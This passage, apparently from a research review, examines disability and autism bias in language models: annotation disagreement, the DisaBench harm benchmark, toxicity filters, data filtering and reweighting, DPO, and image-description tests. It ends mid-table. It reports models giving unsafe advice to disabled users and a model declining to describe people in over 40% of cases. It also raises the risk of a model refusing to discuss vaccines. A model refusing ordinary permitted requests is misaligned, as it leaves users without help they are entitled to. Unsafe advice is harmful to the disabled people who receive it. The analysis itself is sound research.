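The best reply is that annotators need some definition and would not be neutral without one. Without instructions, many people would fall back on the medical model because it is the account they know. In *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief*, six annotators at first agreed less often than chance would predict. They reached moderate agreement after they discussed disputed sentences and the researchers simplified the labels. The AUTALIC researchers also say they based their definition on research into autistic people's own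 views.

This reply justifies giving annotators a definition and offers a reason for choosing this one, but it does not make the resulting labels neutral. AUTALIC's annotators agreed more if they finished soon after the orientation. Rizvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the orientation was important, though it may also mean that some of the agreement came from what the annotators had just been taught. A developer can still use the dataset, but should describe a high score as agreement with a neurodiversity-based definition of ableism.

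The orientation classed "This vaccine causes autism" as ableist because the claim has promoted stigma. This instruction is harder to defend, because a model that learned to treat the claim as an insult as well as a falsehood might refuse to discuss vaccines with a worried parent who needs the evidence.

### People missing from the labelling

Another disputed sentence in AUTALIC recommends applied behaviour analysis, a therapy that many autistic advocates oppose, for "low-functioning autists who can't speak". An annotator objected to both the therapy and the label. The most useful view would come from someone who doesn't speak and has had the therapy, but none of these studies reports such an annotator. AUTALIC relied on university students, and most annotators in *Beyond Keywords* studied computing.

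An annotation task that requires reading hundreds of Reddit posts and typing explanations would exclude many people with an intellectual disability. A developer could instead offer two short answers, read aloud or shown with pictures, and ask which one the person would want a new carer to hear. For people who couldn't do this either, relatives and long-term carers can report what upsets or helps them, but a developer should keep those reports separate from disabled people's own labels.

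*Reclaiming the Loop* (Munir, 2026) recommends matching annotators to the material they judge and recording their reasons, so that combining the labels doesn't erase dissenting views. This would help with the sentence about therapy, where one annotator might object that "it calls him low-functioning" and another that "the therapy hurt me." A developer would respond to the first objection by changing a phrase and to the second by checking the advice.

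The same gap affects tests that aren't about disability. In *Common Sense or Ableism?*, Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks for common sense may rest on assumptions that aren't true of disabled people, including autistic people. For example, a test might count "talk to the other guests" as the only sensible thing to do at a party. Training a model to do well on such questions could undo some of the work done on framing elsewhere.

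### DisaBench

AUTALIC tests whether a model can recognise ableism in other people's writing, while *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tests whether the model's own answers are harmful. Kim, Tanase and Mallon, who work at Microsoft, developed their list of harms with disabled people and with red-teamers, specialists who try to make models fail. More than 100 disabled people took part in workshops, and disabled contributors could veto any category they didn't recognise as a real harm.

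The result was 12 categories in five groups, with 175 prompts.

| Group | Categories and number of prompts |
|---|---|
| Harmful advice | Physical harm (10), lost social or economic opportunities (16), advice to hide one's disability (23) |
| Harmful portrayal or treatment | Dehumanisation (16), stereotyping and mocking (32), erasure (10), worse answers after disclosure (12), pity and glorification (11) |
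| Reinforcing harmful patterns | Neurodiversity and learning (10), mental health (12) |
| Denial of human rights | Excluding people from rights or services (11) |
| Digital strain | Answers that are too long or confusing for some users (12) |

The researchers put 175 prompts to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, which produced 525 answers. Ninety-four of the prompts were adversarial, such as a request for reasons why people with visual impairments should not vote, and the other 81 were ordinary questions. Two of four annotators with experience of disability judged each answer without knowing which model had written it. A fifth person decided the 143 answers on which they disagreed.

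The final harm rate was 23.6%. It was 32.0% for Llama, 22.9% for Grok and 16.0% for Phi-4, Microsoft's own model. Ordinary prompts led to harm 13.9% of the time. The paper doesn't make clear whether that figure includes the disputed answers, so it may not be directly comparable with the 23.6%.

Some of the harmful answers to ordinary questions contained no insulting language. In one, the model told a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. In another, a user who felt unsafe leaving the house asked for everything that could go wrong outside, and the model gave a thorough list. This met the request, but it could worsen the fear of someone with agoraphobia. Half of these ordinary mental health prompts produced a harmful answer.

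The overall rate depends heavily on how one settles the disputes. The original annotators agreed that about 67 of the 525 answers were harmful, or 12.8%. Counting every disputed answer as harmful too would raise the rate to 40%. The rate is 23.6% because the fifth person judged 57 of the disputed answers harmful and 86 safe. That person had experience of red-teaming but not of disability and, according to Kim and colleagues, flagged fewer of the subtle harms. A disabled adjudicator might well have produced a higher rate.

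Average agreement was low (kappa 0.31) and varied greatly by category. It was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, lower for erasure (0.18), and barely above chance for pity (0.09). Kim and colleagues argue that the result for pity reflects real disagreement among disabled people, since the same guidelines produced good agreement on other harms. That is plausible, but the category had only 33 answers, so a few different judgements could have changed its kappa considerably.

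Harm was more common in answers about vision (37.3%) than in those about neurodiversity and learning (17.5%). The prompts differed, so this gap doesn't show that models treat autistic people better than blind people. Probably none of the four annotators had experience of every condition, and each tended to give the highest harm ratings to categories close to their own experience. The research team had no Deaf member and relied on workshops and published research for that perspective.

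Kim and colleagues plan to release the prompts and answers but not the annotations, to protect the annotators' privacy. That is understandable with only four annotators, but it means outsiders won't be able to recalculate the harm rate under a different rule, which they can do with AUTALIC.

### GPT-4o as an editor of ableist language

If people disagree this much, a developer might ask whether a model could do the labelling just as well. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) compared GPT-4o with disabled people at finding, explaining and correcting ableist phrases in short stories that GPT-4o had written about disabled characters.

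In the first part, 110 disabled people marked up a story about someone with their own kind of disability. Their agreement was again low to moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.18 for the story about autism. The researchers merged the participants' comments into one human version for each story. In the second part, more than 100 other disabled people compared the human versions with GPT-4o's, believing that AI had produced both.

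Overall, 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's version, 23.4% preferred the human one, and 32.7% had no preference. Participants liked GPT-4o's clear and consistent style. But when they rated the corrections alone, the two did not differ significantly. The study therefore supports GPT-4o's presentation more than its judgement about what is ableist.

The comparison also put the human version at a disadvantage. GPT-4o drafted summaries of several people's comments, and the researchers edited them under a rule that kept conflicting views in, so it's not surprising that readers found the result wordy and inconsistent. An experienced disabled editor working alone might have done much better. All the participants had a degree and some training in diversity or disability, so they may have been unusually receptive to this kind of correction.

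Some participants complained that both versions changed too much. One objected that removing a mention of Deafness had weakened a character's story. Another objected to softened language about mental health, writing that "diluting it is ableist". In a story about an autistic engineer, GPT-4o changed "exceptional focus and pattern-recognition skills" to "keen focus and problem-solving skills". This edit avoids a stereotype, but the same edit to a reference for a real engineer who was exceptionally good at recognising patterns would remove a true and useful fact.

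A writing tool could reduce this problem by offering several corrections and letting the writer reject them all, as participants suggested. When a model edits its own training data, there is no writer to reject the edits, so a person should check whether they removed any facts.

### What filters and LLM judges miss

Kim and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation system and a hate speech classifier on DisaBench's answers. These automatic filters caught 1% and 2% of the harmful answers, all in the stereotyping category. As with Phutane and colleagues' hiring conversations, the filters missed harm that wasn't worded abusively.

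Filters can also flag harmless statements. *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief* cites research in which a toxicity model rated "I am a person with mental illnesses" seven times as toxic as "I am a person". A developer who used such a filter to choose between answers could teach a model to avoid mentioning disability, while leaving the dangerous advice in place.

An LLM judge can at least consider context, but the results so far give little reason to trust one alone. Gupta and Buryi's two judges disagreed more than chance would predict about whether answers were infantilising. Even if judges agreed well, that wouldn't be enough to trust them, since Gemma 2 and Mistral agreed with each other far more than models agreed with people. Kim and colleagues chose not to release an automated judge with DisaBench.

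Asking a model about its attitudes is a poor way to choose a model to judge ableism. Rizvi and colleagues gave nine models a standard questionnaire on acceptance of autistic people, then a disguised version that was reworded and mixed with unrelated questions. Six of the nine gave less accepting answers to the disguised version, though the rewording itself may explain some of the change. A developer would learn more by comparing a model's labels with those of disabled people on the answers it will have to score.

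### A test before release

A release test should treat dangerous answers differently from disputed ones. Kim and colleagues make a similar distinction between outputs a model should never produce and those whose acceptability depends on context and community norms. A suitable test would combine several kinds of prompt, with different people checking each kind.

| What to test | Who should check it | What counts as a problem |
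|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests for practical advice | Specialists and people with the disability | Any unsafe or false advice |
| The same question with and without a diagnosis | People with the diagnosis, who see both answers | A change that the diagnosis doesn't justify |
| Requests that require a plain account of impairment, such as a benefits form | Carers, advisers and disabled people who have used such forms | A missing or softened fact |
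| Messages in which users describe themselves, including as "aspies" | People who use those terms and people who dislike them | Refusing to help, or correcting the user |
| Answers that might express pity or excessive praise | Several annotators from each group affected | A pattern that most of one group objects to, even if others don't |

For pity and praise, the developer should publish how each group voted, since a single score would hide the disagreement. An LLM judge could help with the rest once its labels match people's closely enough on a sample. People should still read a random selection of the answers it passes, because checking only the flagged ones would not reveal what it missed.

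The test also has to be large enough to find rare failures. If a model gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 100, a test with ten prompts will miss the problem about 90% of the time. A tester would need about 300 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer. DisaBench's ten prompts on physical harm can reveal a serious problem, but ten safe answers are too few to show that a model is ready for release.

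## Choosing and filtering training data

If a model fails a release test, its developer can change the text used to train the next one. The developer could remove text that frames disability as a deficit, reweight sources so that some appear more often in training, add text by disabled authors, or rewrite documents and generate new ones. Suppose the training data includes a 2005 charity leaflet about a boy called Sam. Its author writes that Sam "suffers from autism", doesn't speak, and once had a seizure in the bath.

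| Option | What happens to the leaflet | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | The model never sees it. | The seizure warning disappears along with the framing. |
| Reweight | The model sees it less often than, say, autistic people's blogs. | Medical information becomes rarer too. |
| Add | The model sees it alongside accounts by autistic people with epilepsy. | The new authors may have little in common with Sam. |
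| Rewrite | The model sees "Sam is autistic, doesn't speak, and once had a seizure in the bath." | The rewriting may drop or invent facts. |

All four options are slow to test, because the developer has to train a model to see what difference they make.

### How much one article matters

*The BBC Wrote About Autism Using the Language of Tragedy* (Ruttenberg, 2026) warns that one news article can leave "a permanent statistical association" in AI systems, and that every model trained afterwards will retain it. A rough calculation suggests this is unlikely. A 1,000-word article is about 1,300 tokens. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes of three well-known training collections.

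| Collection | Tokens | One article's share |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 300 billion | 1 in 230 million |
| RedPajama | 1 trillion | 1 in 770 million |
| Nemotron-CC | 7 trillion | 1 in 5.4 billion |

These shares understate the article's influence on how a model writes about autism, because most of each collection is not about autism. Suppose one token in 100,000 comes from a text about autism. Nemotron-CC would then contain 70 million such tokens, and the article would account for about one in 54,000 of them. If 100 websites carried the article, the copies would account for about one in 540. Over half the documents in such collections have at least one duplicate.

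A model might memorise a striking sentence it saw 100 times without adopting the sentence's view of autism. Ruttenberg's worry is more reasonable about the press as a whole, because a thousand different articles in the same style would make up nearly 2% of the autism text in this example and would reinforce one another. A developer should therefore look for patterns across whole sources rather than search for individual articles.

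### Removing text

To remove deficit-based text, a developer needs a classifier that scores each document and a threshold above which to delete it. The classifiers tested so far are not accurate enough. With the language models that Rizvi and colleagues tested, a developer would delete about five acceptable sentences for every ableist one. Even a perfect classifier would remove some facts, because a clinical page full of "deficits" may also contain the best available account of epilepsy in autistic people.

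Developers already filter training text for toxicity, and toxicity classifiers have mistaken mentions of disability for abuse. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, tested Perspective, a tool that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. It scored "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a tall person" 0.03. The effect was much smaller when the researchers inserted disability phrases into 1,000 sentences from Reddit. Phrases that disability guidelines recommend raised the score by an average of 0.007, and phrases the guidelines advise against, such as "an insane person", raised it by 0.057.

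The comments that developers use to train such classifiers are probably part of the cause. In one public dataset, annotators labelled 21% of the comments mentioning mental illness as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Comments about mental illness also mentioned guns, homelessness and drugs unusually often. A classifier trained on this dataset can learn to treat mentions of mental illness as a sign of toxicity.

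In *Automated Ableism* (2023), Venkit, Srinath and Wilson inserted different disability terms into sentences from Reddit and Twitter and scored them with Toxic-BERT, another toxicity classifier. Everyday terms such as "autistic", "deaf" and "blind" averaged 0.48, while clinical terms such as "autism spectrum disorder" averaged 0.10. A version of the classifier intended to be less biased gave averages of 0.25 and 0.07. The everyday group also included "mentally handicapped", a term many people find offensive, which may have raised the average. But "autistic" also received very high scores, according to an earlier report on the research, *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (2021).

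A filter built on such a classifier would be more likely to delete a blog post beginning "I am an autistic student" than a clinic's page about autism spectrum disorder. The filtered data would then be more clinical than the original, although the developer wanted it to be less clinical.

Toxicity classifiers also miss ableism. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) found that classifiers gave ableist comments an average toxicity score of 2.46, compared with 7.07 from disabled people.

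### Whether current filters are better

The best recent evidence is encouraging. In September 2026, Wang and Song's *Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested four current language models as hate speech classifiers. It used 421 sentence templates, 96 of them harmless, and inserted the names of seven groups, including disabled people, into each. When only the group's name changed, most of the differences between groups in the rate of wrongly flagged harmless sentences disappeared. The models also showed no clear tendency to miss more hate against disabled people than against other groups.

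The differences that disappeared had come mainly from reclaimed slurs, which the full test includes for only some groups. A filter using these models might therefore keep "I am a deaf person" but still delete posts by autistic people who call themselves "aspies". The test measures how well models detect hate, so it doesn't show whether they could detect deficit-based framing that is politely worded.

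Other models still make the older mistake of flagging harmless text. *Moderating Harm* (2025) describes GPT and Gemini models flagging YouTube comments that mentioned mental health but that human reviewers considered harmless. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), two small models flagged a sentence about the relief of coming out to one's parents.

Running a large model over trillions of tokens is expensive, so developers have a reason to filter training data with word lists and small classifiers instead. Word lists ignore context. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reported that filtering with a word list had disproportionately removed text related to minorities from C4, a widely used collection of web pages.

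Outsiders often can't tell which filters a company uses. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports for *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) and found that several, including those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not describe any filtering of harmful text. They also ran seven filters on web text that mentioned named people. The toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of it. Filters that kept only pages resembling Wikipedia removed 11% to 17%, and filters that kept pages resembling those recommended on Reddit removed 33% to 45%.

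Quality filters may therefore affect disability text more than toxicity filters do. A filter that favours pages like Wikipedia's could rank an encyclopaedia entry on autism above an autistic person's forum post. This is a guess, because Stranisci and Hardmeier compared people by gender and origin, not disability.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a follow-up by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), has the same gap. It examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. A word list had flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. In a sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. This is not a general error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed. One classifier mistakenly flagged a plain description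 of how clinicians examine warts, which suggests a risk for disability text as well.

### Reweighting sources

Reweighting keeps every document but changes how often the model sees it. If source i contains nᵢ tokens and has weight wᵢ, its share of the training text is:

share of source i = wᵢnᵢ / (sum of wn over all sources)

Suppose autistic people wrote 5% of a collection's text about autism and the developer wants their share to be 20%. If their text gets a weight of w and every other source keeps a weight of 1, then 5w / (5w + 95) = 0.20, so w is 4.75. The model would be trained on each of their texts nearly five times as often as before.

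Repeating existing text in the training data takes little work, because nobody has to find new text or judge individual documents. But repetition makes a model more likely to memorise passages, including private details, and a few prolific bloggers could come to represent everyone. If the developer gives medical sources less weight, the model may also learn less about medicine.

The developer still has to decide which sources to favour, and autism charities are one option. In *Who Tweets for the autistic community?*, Akbulut and Bird (2025) examined whose language different organisations share. They trained a simple language model on 5.1 million tweets about autism, then trained a separate copy further for each of four groups, using about 1.7 million tweets in total. The groups were autistic people, parents of autistic children, organisations that described themselves as self-advocacy groups,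 and other autism organisations. If two groups used a word in similar contexts, the word's vectors in their two models stayed close together.

Akbulut and Bird concluded that the language of self-advocacy groups was closer to that of autistic people, and the language of other organisations closer to that of parents. Their statistic, β₃, compares the two kinds of organisation. Writing S for the average similarity of word vectors:

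β₃ = [S(self-advocacy groups, autistic people) − S(self-advocacy groups, parents)] − [S(other organisations, autistic people) − S(other organisations, parents)]

The average was very small, at 0.015 standard deviations, but it stayed positive under all 48 settings of the language model, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

The statistic also doesn't fully support the conclusion. Akbulut and Bird present two tests, one for each kind of organisation, but both gave exactly 0.01471 because swapping the labels leaves the formula unchanged. A positive β₃ means that self-advocacy groups lean more towards autistic people's language than other organisations do, but it doesn't prove that the other organisations are closer to parents than to autistic people. CRAE's *Who Tweets for the autistic community?* (2025), a summary by an autism research centre at University College London, adds "two big ifs": whether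 Twitter represents the community, and whether the automatic sorting of users introduced errors.

Even this modest result is a reason not to treat "autism organisations" as a single source, or as a substitute for autistic people. A developer could label text by whether it comes from autistic people, self-advocacy groups, parents, other charities or clinicians, and set a weight for each. Parents' writing should keep some weight. Akbulut and Bird cite estimates that about a third of adults diagnosed in childhood have severe difficulties with communication, so autistic people's tweets probably leave many of them out. Parents may have written most of the available text about these adults' daily lives.

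### Adding text by disabled authors

Adding text avoids having to decide what to delete, and a fairly small amount could make a difference to a narrow subject. The autistic people in Akbulut and Bird's study wrote about 6.8 million words of tweets, or roughly 9 million tokens. That is about one token for every 780,000 in Nemotron-CC. But if Nemotron-CC had 70 million tokens of text about autism, as in the earlier example, the added tweets would make up about 11% of the combined autism text.

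Plenty of such writing exists. Neuroscience News' *Listening to the Voices of Autism* describes a study of more than 700,000 Reddit posts, in which people discussed music, food, friendships and the strain of masking. Diagnostic criteria don't cover these subjects, and a model needs them to describe an autistic person as more than a diagnosis.

The main difficulty with collecting more writing by disabled people is consent. In her dissertation, *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), Rizvi, the lead researcher on the AUTALIC dataset, objects to companies reusing people's writing without their knowledge or consent. Rizvi is neurodivergent and thinks her own online writing probably became training data this way. A developer who scraped more writing by disabled people in the name of inclusion would be repeating the practice.

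Finding disabled authors automatically also means guessing who is disabled. Jaiswal and Washington (2024) tried to distinguish autistic people from others by their tweets, as a possible way to screen for autism, and concluded that developers should involve the autistic community in planning and consent. It would be safer to invite authors, pay them, and explain that withdrawing a text after training may not remove its influence. Inviting only people who write easily would exclude many, so the developer should also offer interviews and accept contributions made with communication devices.

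Disabled authors sometimes describe their own lives in deficit terms. A developer who kept only the positive contributions would be deciding for these authors which of their views to include in the training data.

### Rewriting and generating documents

Developers can instruct a language model to change a document's framing but keep its facts. Rewriting preserves more information than deletion, but it takes a lot of computing and careful checking. When GPT-4o edited the story about an autistic engineer, it replaced "pattern-recognition" with "problem-solving", a small factual change that a checker could easily miss.

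Some documents should keep their original wording. If a developer rewrote psychiatric papers from the 1940s in affirming language, a model would learn a false history of psychiatry. Rewriting an autistic woman's account of her own suffering would misrepresent her. Rewriting is best suited to general explanatory pages, where the exact words are not historical or personal evidence.

Distortion is more likely when generating new documents because there is no original to check them against. The posts that Bombieri and colleagues collected from language models were more optimistic than posts written by disabled people. Training on such posts would pass that optimism on to the next model.

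Generated text can be too gloomy as well. Bombieri and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and other models filled in questionnaires as if they were disabled people, and reported less education, lower incomes and less satisfaction with life. Some of this may be accurate, since disabled people do have lower incomes on average, but a collection of invented lives could make what is true on average seem true of every disabled person. Basing each generated document on a real account that its author has agreed to share would help, as would having people with the same disability check a sample.

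### Keeping bad text and correcting the model later

Removing bad text may also make a model harder to correct. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made models less likely to produce toxicity but also worse at recognising it. A model trained without any deficit-based framing might likewise fail to identify it in a school report that a parent asked it to check.

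In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic training text can be useful if the developer corrects the model afterwards. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text, and added text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They then tried several corrections, including steering, which adjusts the network's internal activity while it generates text. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about minority groups, including disabled people.

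| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the one trained only on filtered text. After each correction, it was the less toxic of the two, although the difference was small after supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues think training on more toxic text gives a model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which is easier to suppress. With steering, however, toxicity rose again once 4chan made up more than 10% of the training text.

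Li and colleagues ran a small experiment, training each version only twice, on at most 25.7 billion tokens. They also scored the answers with Perspective, the tool that rated "I am a deaf person" as fairly toxic, so the scores may be less reliable for answers about disability.

It is also unclear whether the result applies to deficit-based framing, which is polite, common and mixed with useful facts. Abuse is rare in filtered web text, so adding some gives a model examples it would otherwise lack. For autism, the model may instead lack affirming accounts. In a smaller experiment with artificial data, Li and colleagues found that a model represented a rare pattern more distinctly as they added examples of it. By analogy, adding affirming text might help more than deleting clinical text.

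Developers can also keep a document and label it. Li and colleagues tested a 2023 method in which developers mark each training document as toxic or non-toxic, then prompt the finished model for a non-toxic answer. It reduced the ToxiGen score from 41.40 to 18.99, but reduced the score on a second set of prompts only from 31.15 to 30.09. A developer could label Sam's leaflet "charity leaflet, 2005". The model would still be trained on the seizure warning, and might learn to associate "suffers from autism" with charity writing from that period.

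No large-scale pretraining experiment on disability framing is known, so it is unclear which of these methods works best. A developer could start by training several small models on the same collection, changing only the method used for text about disability, and then give them all the same preference tuning. Disabled people could compare the answers without knowing which model produced them, while clinicians checked whether each model still warned against leaving a child with epilepsy alone in the bath.

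## Fine-tuning models towards other framings

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so a developer can try a new way of describing autism without repeating the most expensive stage of training. The developer can train the model on examples of good answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, or on examples that another language model has graded against written principles. All of these methods move the model towards whatever framing the examples favour, even if it is worse than the original.

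### Training on good answers

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in a set of sample answers. If several hundred answers call autism a developmental disability and explain what helps, the model will tend to answer that way. The training data includes no answers marked as bad, so a phrase such as "devastating disorder" becomes less likely only because other wording becomes more likely.

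Preference tuning also uses bad answers, which helps a great deal in some tasks. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) compared the two methods on attributional style, how people habitually explain events, such as blaming a failed exam on stupidity or on lack of sleep. The researchers trained models to rewrite such explanations to be less self-defeating. Supervised fine-tuning produced small gains and lowered coherence by 0.19 points on a five-point scale. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) produced gains three to five times as large and raised coherence by 0.08. A language model had chosen the preferred answers, but a human expert also favoured the DPO version in 84 of 100 blind comparisons.

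DPO did not consistently beat supervised fine-tuning in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, where Kim, Lee and colleagues tested nine variants of DPO on two models that interpret medical images. It did reduce severe hallucinations. The earlier result on rewriting explanations is more relevant to disability framing, because rewriting changes how a text presents the same events, though neither study concerned disability.

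### The DPO loss, with an example

DPO adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that is lower when the model favours the preferred answers more strongly. In slightly simplified notation, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, give the loss for one pair as:

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

- x is the user's question, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one.
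- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y.
- π₀(y | x) is the probability that the reference model assigns to it. The reference model is a frozen copy from before preference tuning, usually the result of supervised fine-tuning.
- β is a positive number that the developer chooses. A higher β keeps the model closer to the reference.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

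The developer averages this loss over all the pairs. Suppose the question is "What is autism?" The preferred answer is "Autism is a developmental disability that affects how people communicate and experience the world." The rejected answer is "Autism is a devastating disorder that cuts people off from the world." The table gives invented values for the natural logarithm of each answer's probability.

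| Answer | Reference model | After some training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −24 | −22 | +2 |
| Rejected | −20 | −25 | −5 |

Before training, the model is identical to the reference, so both changes are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5, or 0.69. The rejected answer is about 55 (e⁴) times as probable as the preferred one. After some training, the difference between the changes is 2 − (−5) = 7. With β at 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.7) = −log 0.67, or 0.40. The preferred answer is then about 20 times as probable as the rejected one.

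The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the preferred answer had fallen to −26 and the rejected one to −29, the changes would still differ by 7 and the loss would still be 0.40, even though both answers would have become less likely. The lost probability would go to answers that nobody had compared, possibly including "I can't discuss medical conditions." A developer should therefore track the probability of the preferred answers as well as the loss.

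DPO can also make a model favour one answer almost exclusively when only a modest majority of judges prefer it. Suppose 70% of judges prefer the first answer about autism and 30% the second. The average loss is lowest when σ equals 0.7, which requires a difference of log(0.7 / 0.3) / 0.1, or about 8.5. The model would then favour the majority's answer by about 88 to 1. Training often stops before this point, and a higher β weakens the effect, but the minority's preferred answer could still almost disappear from the model's output.

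Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary DPO assumes annotators share the same preferences, and describe variants designed to protect minorities. One of these minimises the loss for whichever group the model currently serves worst. Using it for autism would mean deciding which groups to recognise, and disabled people disagree among themselves about what is ableist.

### An experiment on autism therapy

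In *TD-DPO*, the newest preference-tuning experiment on text about autism, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained three models to play the therapist in applied behaviour analysis with autistic children. Their aim, which many autistic advocates would reject, was to reduce sycophancy, which they defined as agreeing with a child's factual mistake or following the child onto another subject.

They took real therapy dialogues and had a language model write a mistaken or evasive reply for the child. They then made pairs of therapist responses that differed by as few words as possible. An autism specialist removed unsuitable pairs, leaving 912 for training and 182 for testing. The table shows how often another specialist judged the models' answers free of sycophancy.

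| Model | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | TD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Chinese-8B | 30% | 60% | 80% | 89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 32% | 65% | 81% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 57% | 88% | 93% |

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning isn't quite fair, because the supervised stage used general therapy dialogues and the DPO stages then added pairs made specifically to reduce sycophancy. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses from those pairs might have closed some of the gap.

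Lai and colleagues developed TD-DPO to address a side effect of ordinary DPO. Because DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected answer, it also lowers the probability of words that the preferred answer shares, which they linked to repetitive and overlong output. TD-DPO gives more weight to the words in the rejected answer that differ than to the shared ones. This could suit disability framing, where a good answer may differ from a bad one only in saying "developmental disability" instead of "devastating disorder".

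Under the therapy rules, the model repeats the instruction and withholds praise when a child changes the subject. But a child who starts talking about trains when asked to name a colour may be bored, or may want to share something. A therapist who favours neurodiversity could mark a warmer response as better, and DPO would train the model towards it just as easily.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment that trains a text-only model to describe disability in a more neutral or affirming way. In 2025, Panda and colleagues still listed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a future direction for reducing the disability bias they had measured.

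### Training on written principles

A developer can have a language model choose the answer in each pair that better follows written principles, instead of asking people to judge every pair. This is cheaper, but the results depend heavily on how the principles are worded. Suppose a father needs help with a support form for his son, who runs into traffic. The principle "speak positively about disabled people" might favour an answer that describes the boy's energy, while "state any difficulty that the reader needs to know about" would favour one that mentions him running into traffic.

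In *BiasGuard*, Fan, Chen and Liu (2025) used written rules to train a model to detect bias. The rules defined several kinds of bias and gave steps for analysing a sentence's structure, intention and attitude. A larger model produced examples of reasoning that followed the rules, and the researchers used these examples for supervised fine-tuning. They then sampled eight attempts at each text from the fine-tuned model and used DPO to favour attempts that reached the right label over those that didn't.

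Much of the benefit seems to come from having explicit rules. On one set of implicitly toxic sentences, GPT-4o labelled 54% correctly without the rules and 75% with the rules in its prompt, while BiasGuard reached 81%. On a set of social media posts, GPT-4o with the rules scored 81% and BiasGuard 74%. BiasGuard also wrongly flagged harmless posts more often (13.2% against 5.6%).

Fan and colleagues give gender, race and age as examples of the biases their rules cover. A version for disability would need rules about polite wording, such as how to tell whether "deficit" is used for a diagnostic criterion or as a judgement of a person. It would also need tests to check that sentences such as "I am autistic" aren't wrongly flagged.

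### A test on image descriptions

The most direct test of fine-tuning for disability framing, in January 2026, measured interpretive fidelity in 15 vision-language models, which can answer questions about images. Researchers gave each model realistic synthetic pictures of people with the prompt "Describe the person in the image," then repeated the request and asked the model to consider that the person might have a disability. They used nine categories of disability, including one for autism and ADHD.

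The language model Qwen2.5-72B compared the two descriptions of each person and flagged unsupported claims about the person's abilities, feelings or limitations. It also flagged pitying or deficit-based framing and stereotypes, such as calling someone "brave" because of a disability.

Some of the additions were extensive. Grok 4 described a young woman reading in a library in 94 words. When the prompt mentioned a possible mental health disorder, it wrote 929 words, including suggestions that her concentration might reflect ADHD and her neat stack of books a compulsive tendency. Gemini 2.5 Flash described a man holding papers in an empty warehouse, then added that echoes and glare might overwhelm him if he had a sensory or cognitive disorder.

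Across the 15 models, about 44% of the disability descriptions contained unsupported inferences about people. The rate was highest, at 72.6%, in the category that included autism and ADHD. Deficit-based framing was much rarer, but it was also most common in that category, at 7.2%.

The prompt partly explains this speculation, since a model asked to consider an invisible disability can either speculate or ignore part of the request. The experiment did not test whether a model would also speculate about someone's mind after a user mentioned a diagnosis in passing, which would be more worrying.

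The judge also had no access to the pictures and used the neutral description as its only record of the facts. If the second description included a true detail that the first had left out, the judge could have wrongly marked it as speculation. On 120 descriptions involving vision impairment, the judge agreed well with human annotators, with a kappa of 0.72 for unsupported inference and 0.81 for framing. The researchers did not check its judgements about autism in the same way.

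The judges that Gupta and Buryi used did much worse on a related question, whether chatbot answers treated neurodivergence as an illness. Their agreement was 0.01, no better than chance. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the image judge's, because it measures agreement between models rather than agreement with people. The image judge also had an easier task. It could compare each description with a neutral one and had to quote the offending phrase. This suggests giving judges of chatbot answers a reference answer too.

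### Prompting compared with training

The researchers first tried a prompt that still mentioned the disability but asked for a description that was "factual and neutral, avoiding assumptions, stereotypes or character judgments". On average, this cut unsupported inference from about 44% to 6%. The table shows seven of the 15 models. Abstention means that a model declined to describe the person.

| Model | Unsupported inference before | After | Abstention before | After |
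|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.1% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 36.8% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.1% | 0% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
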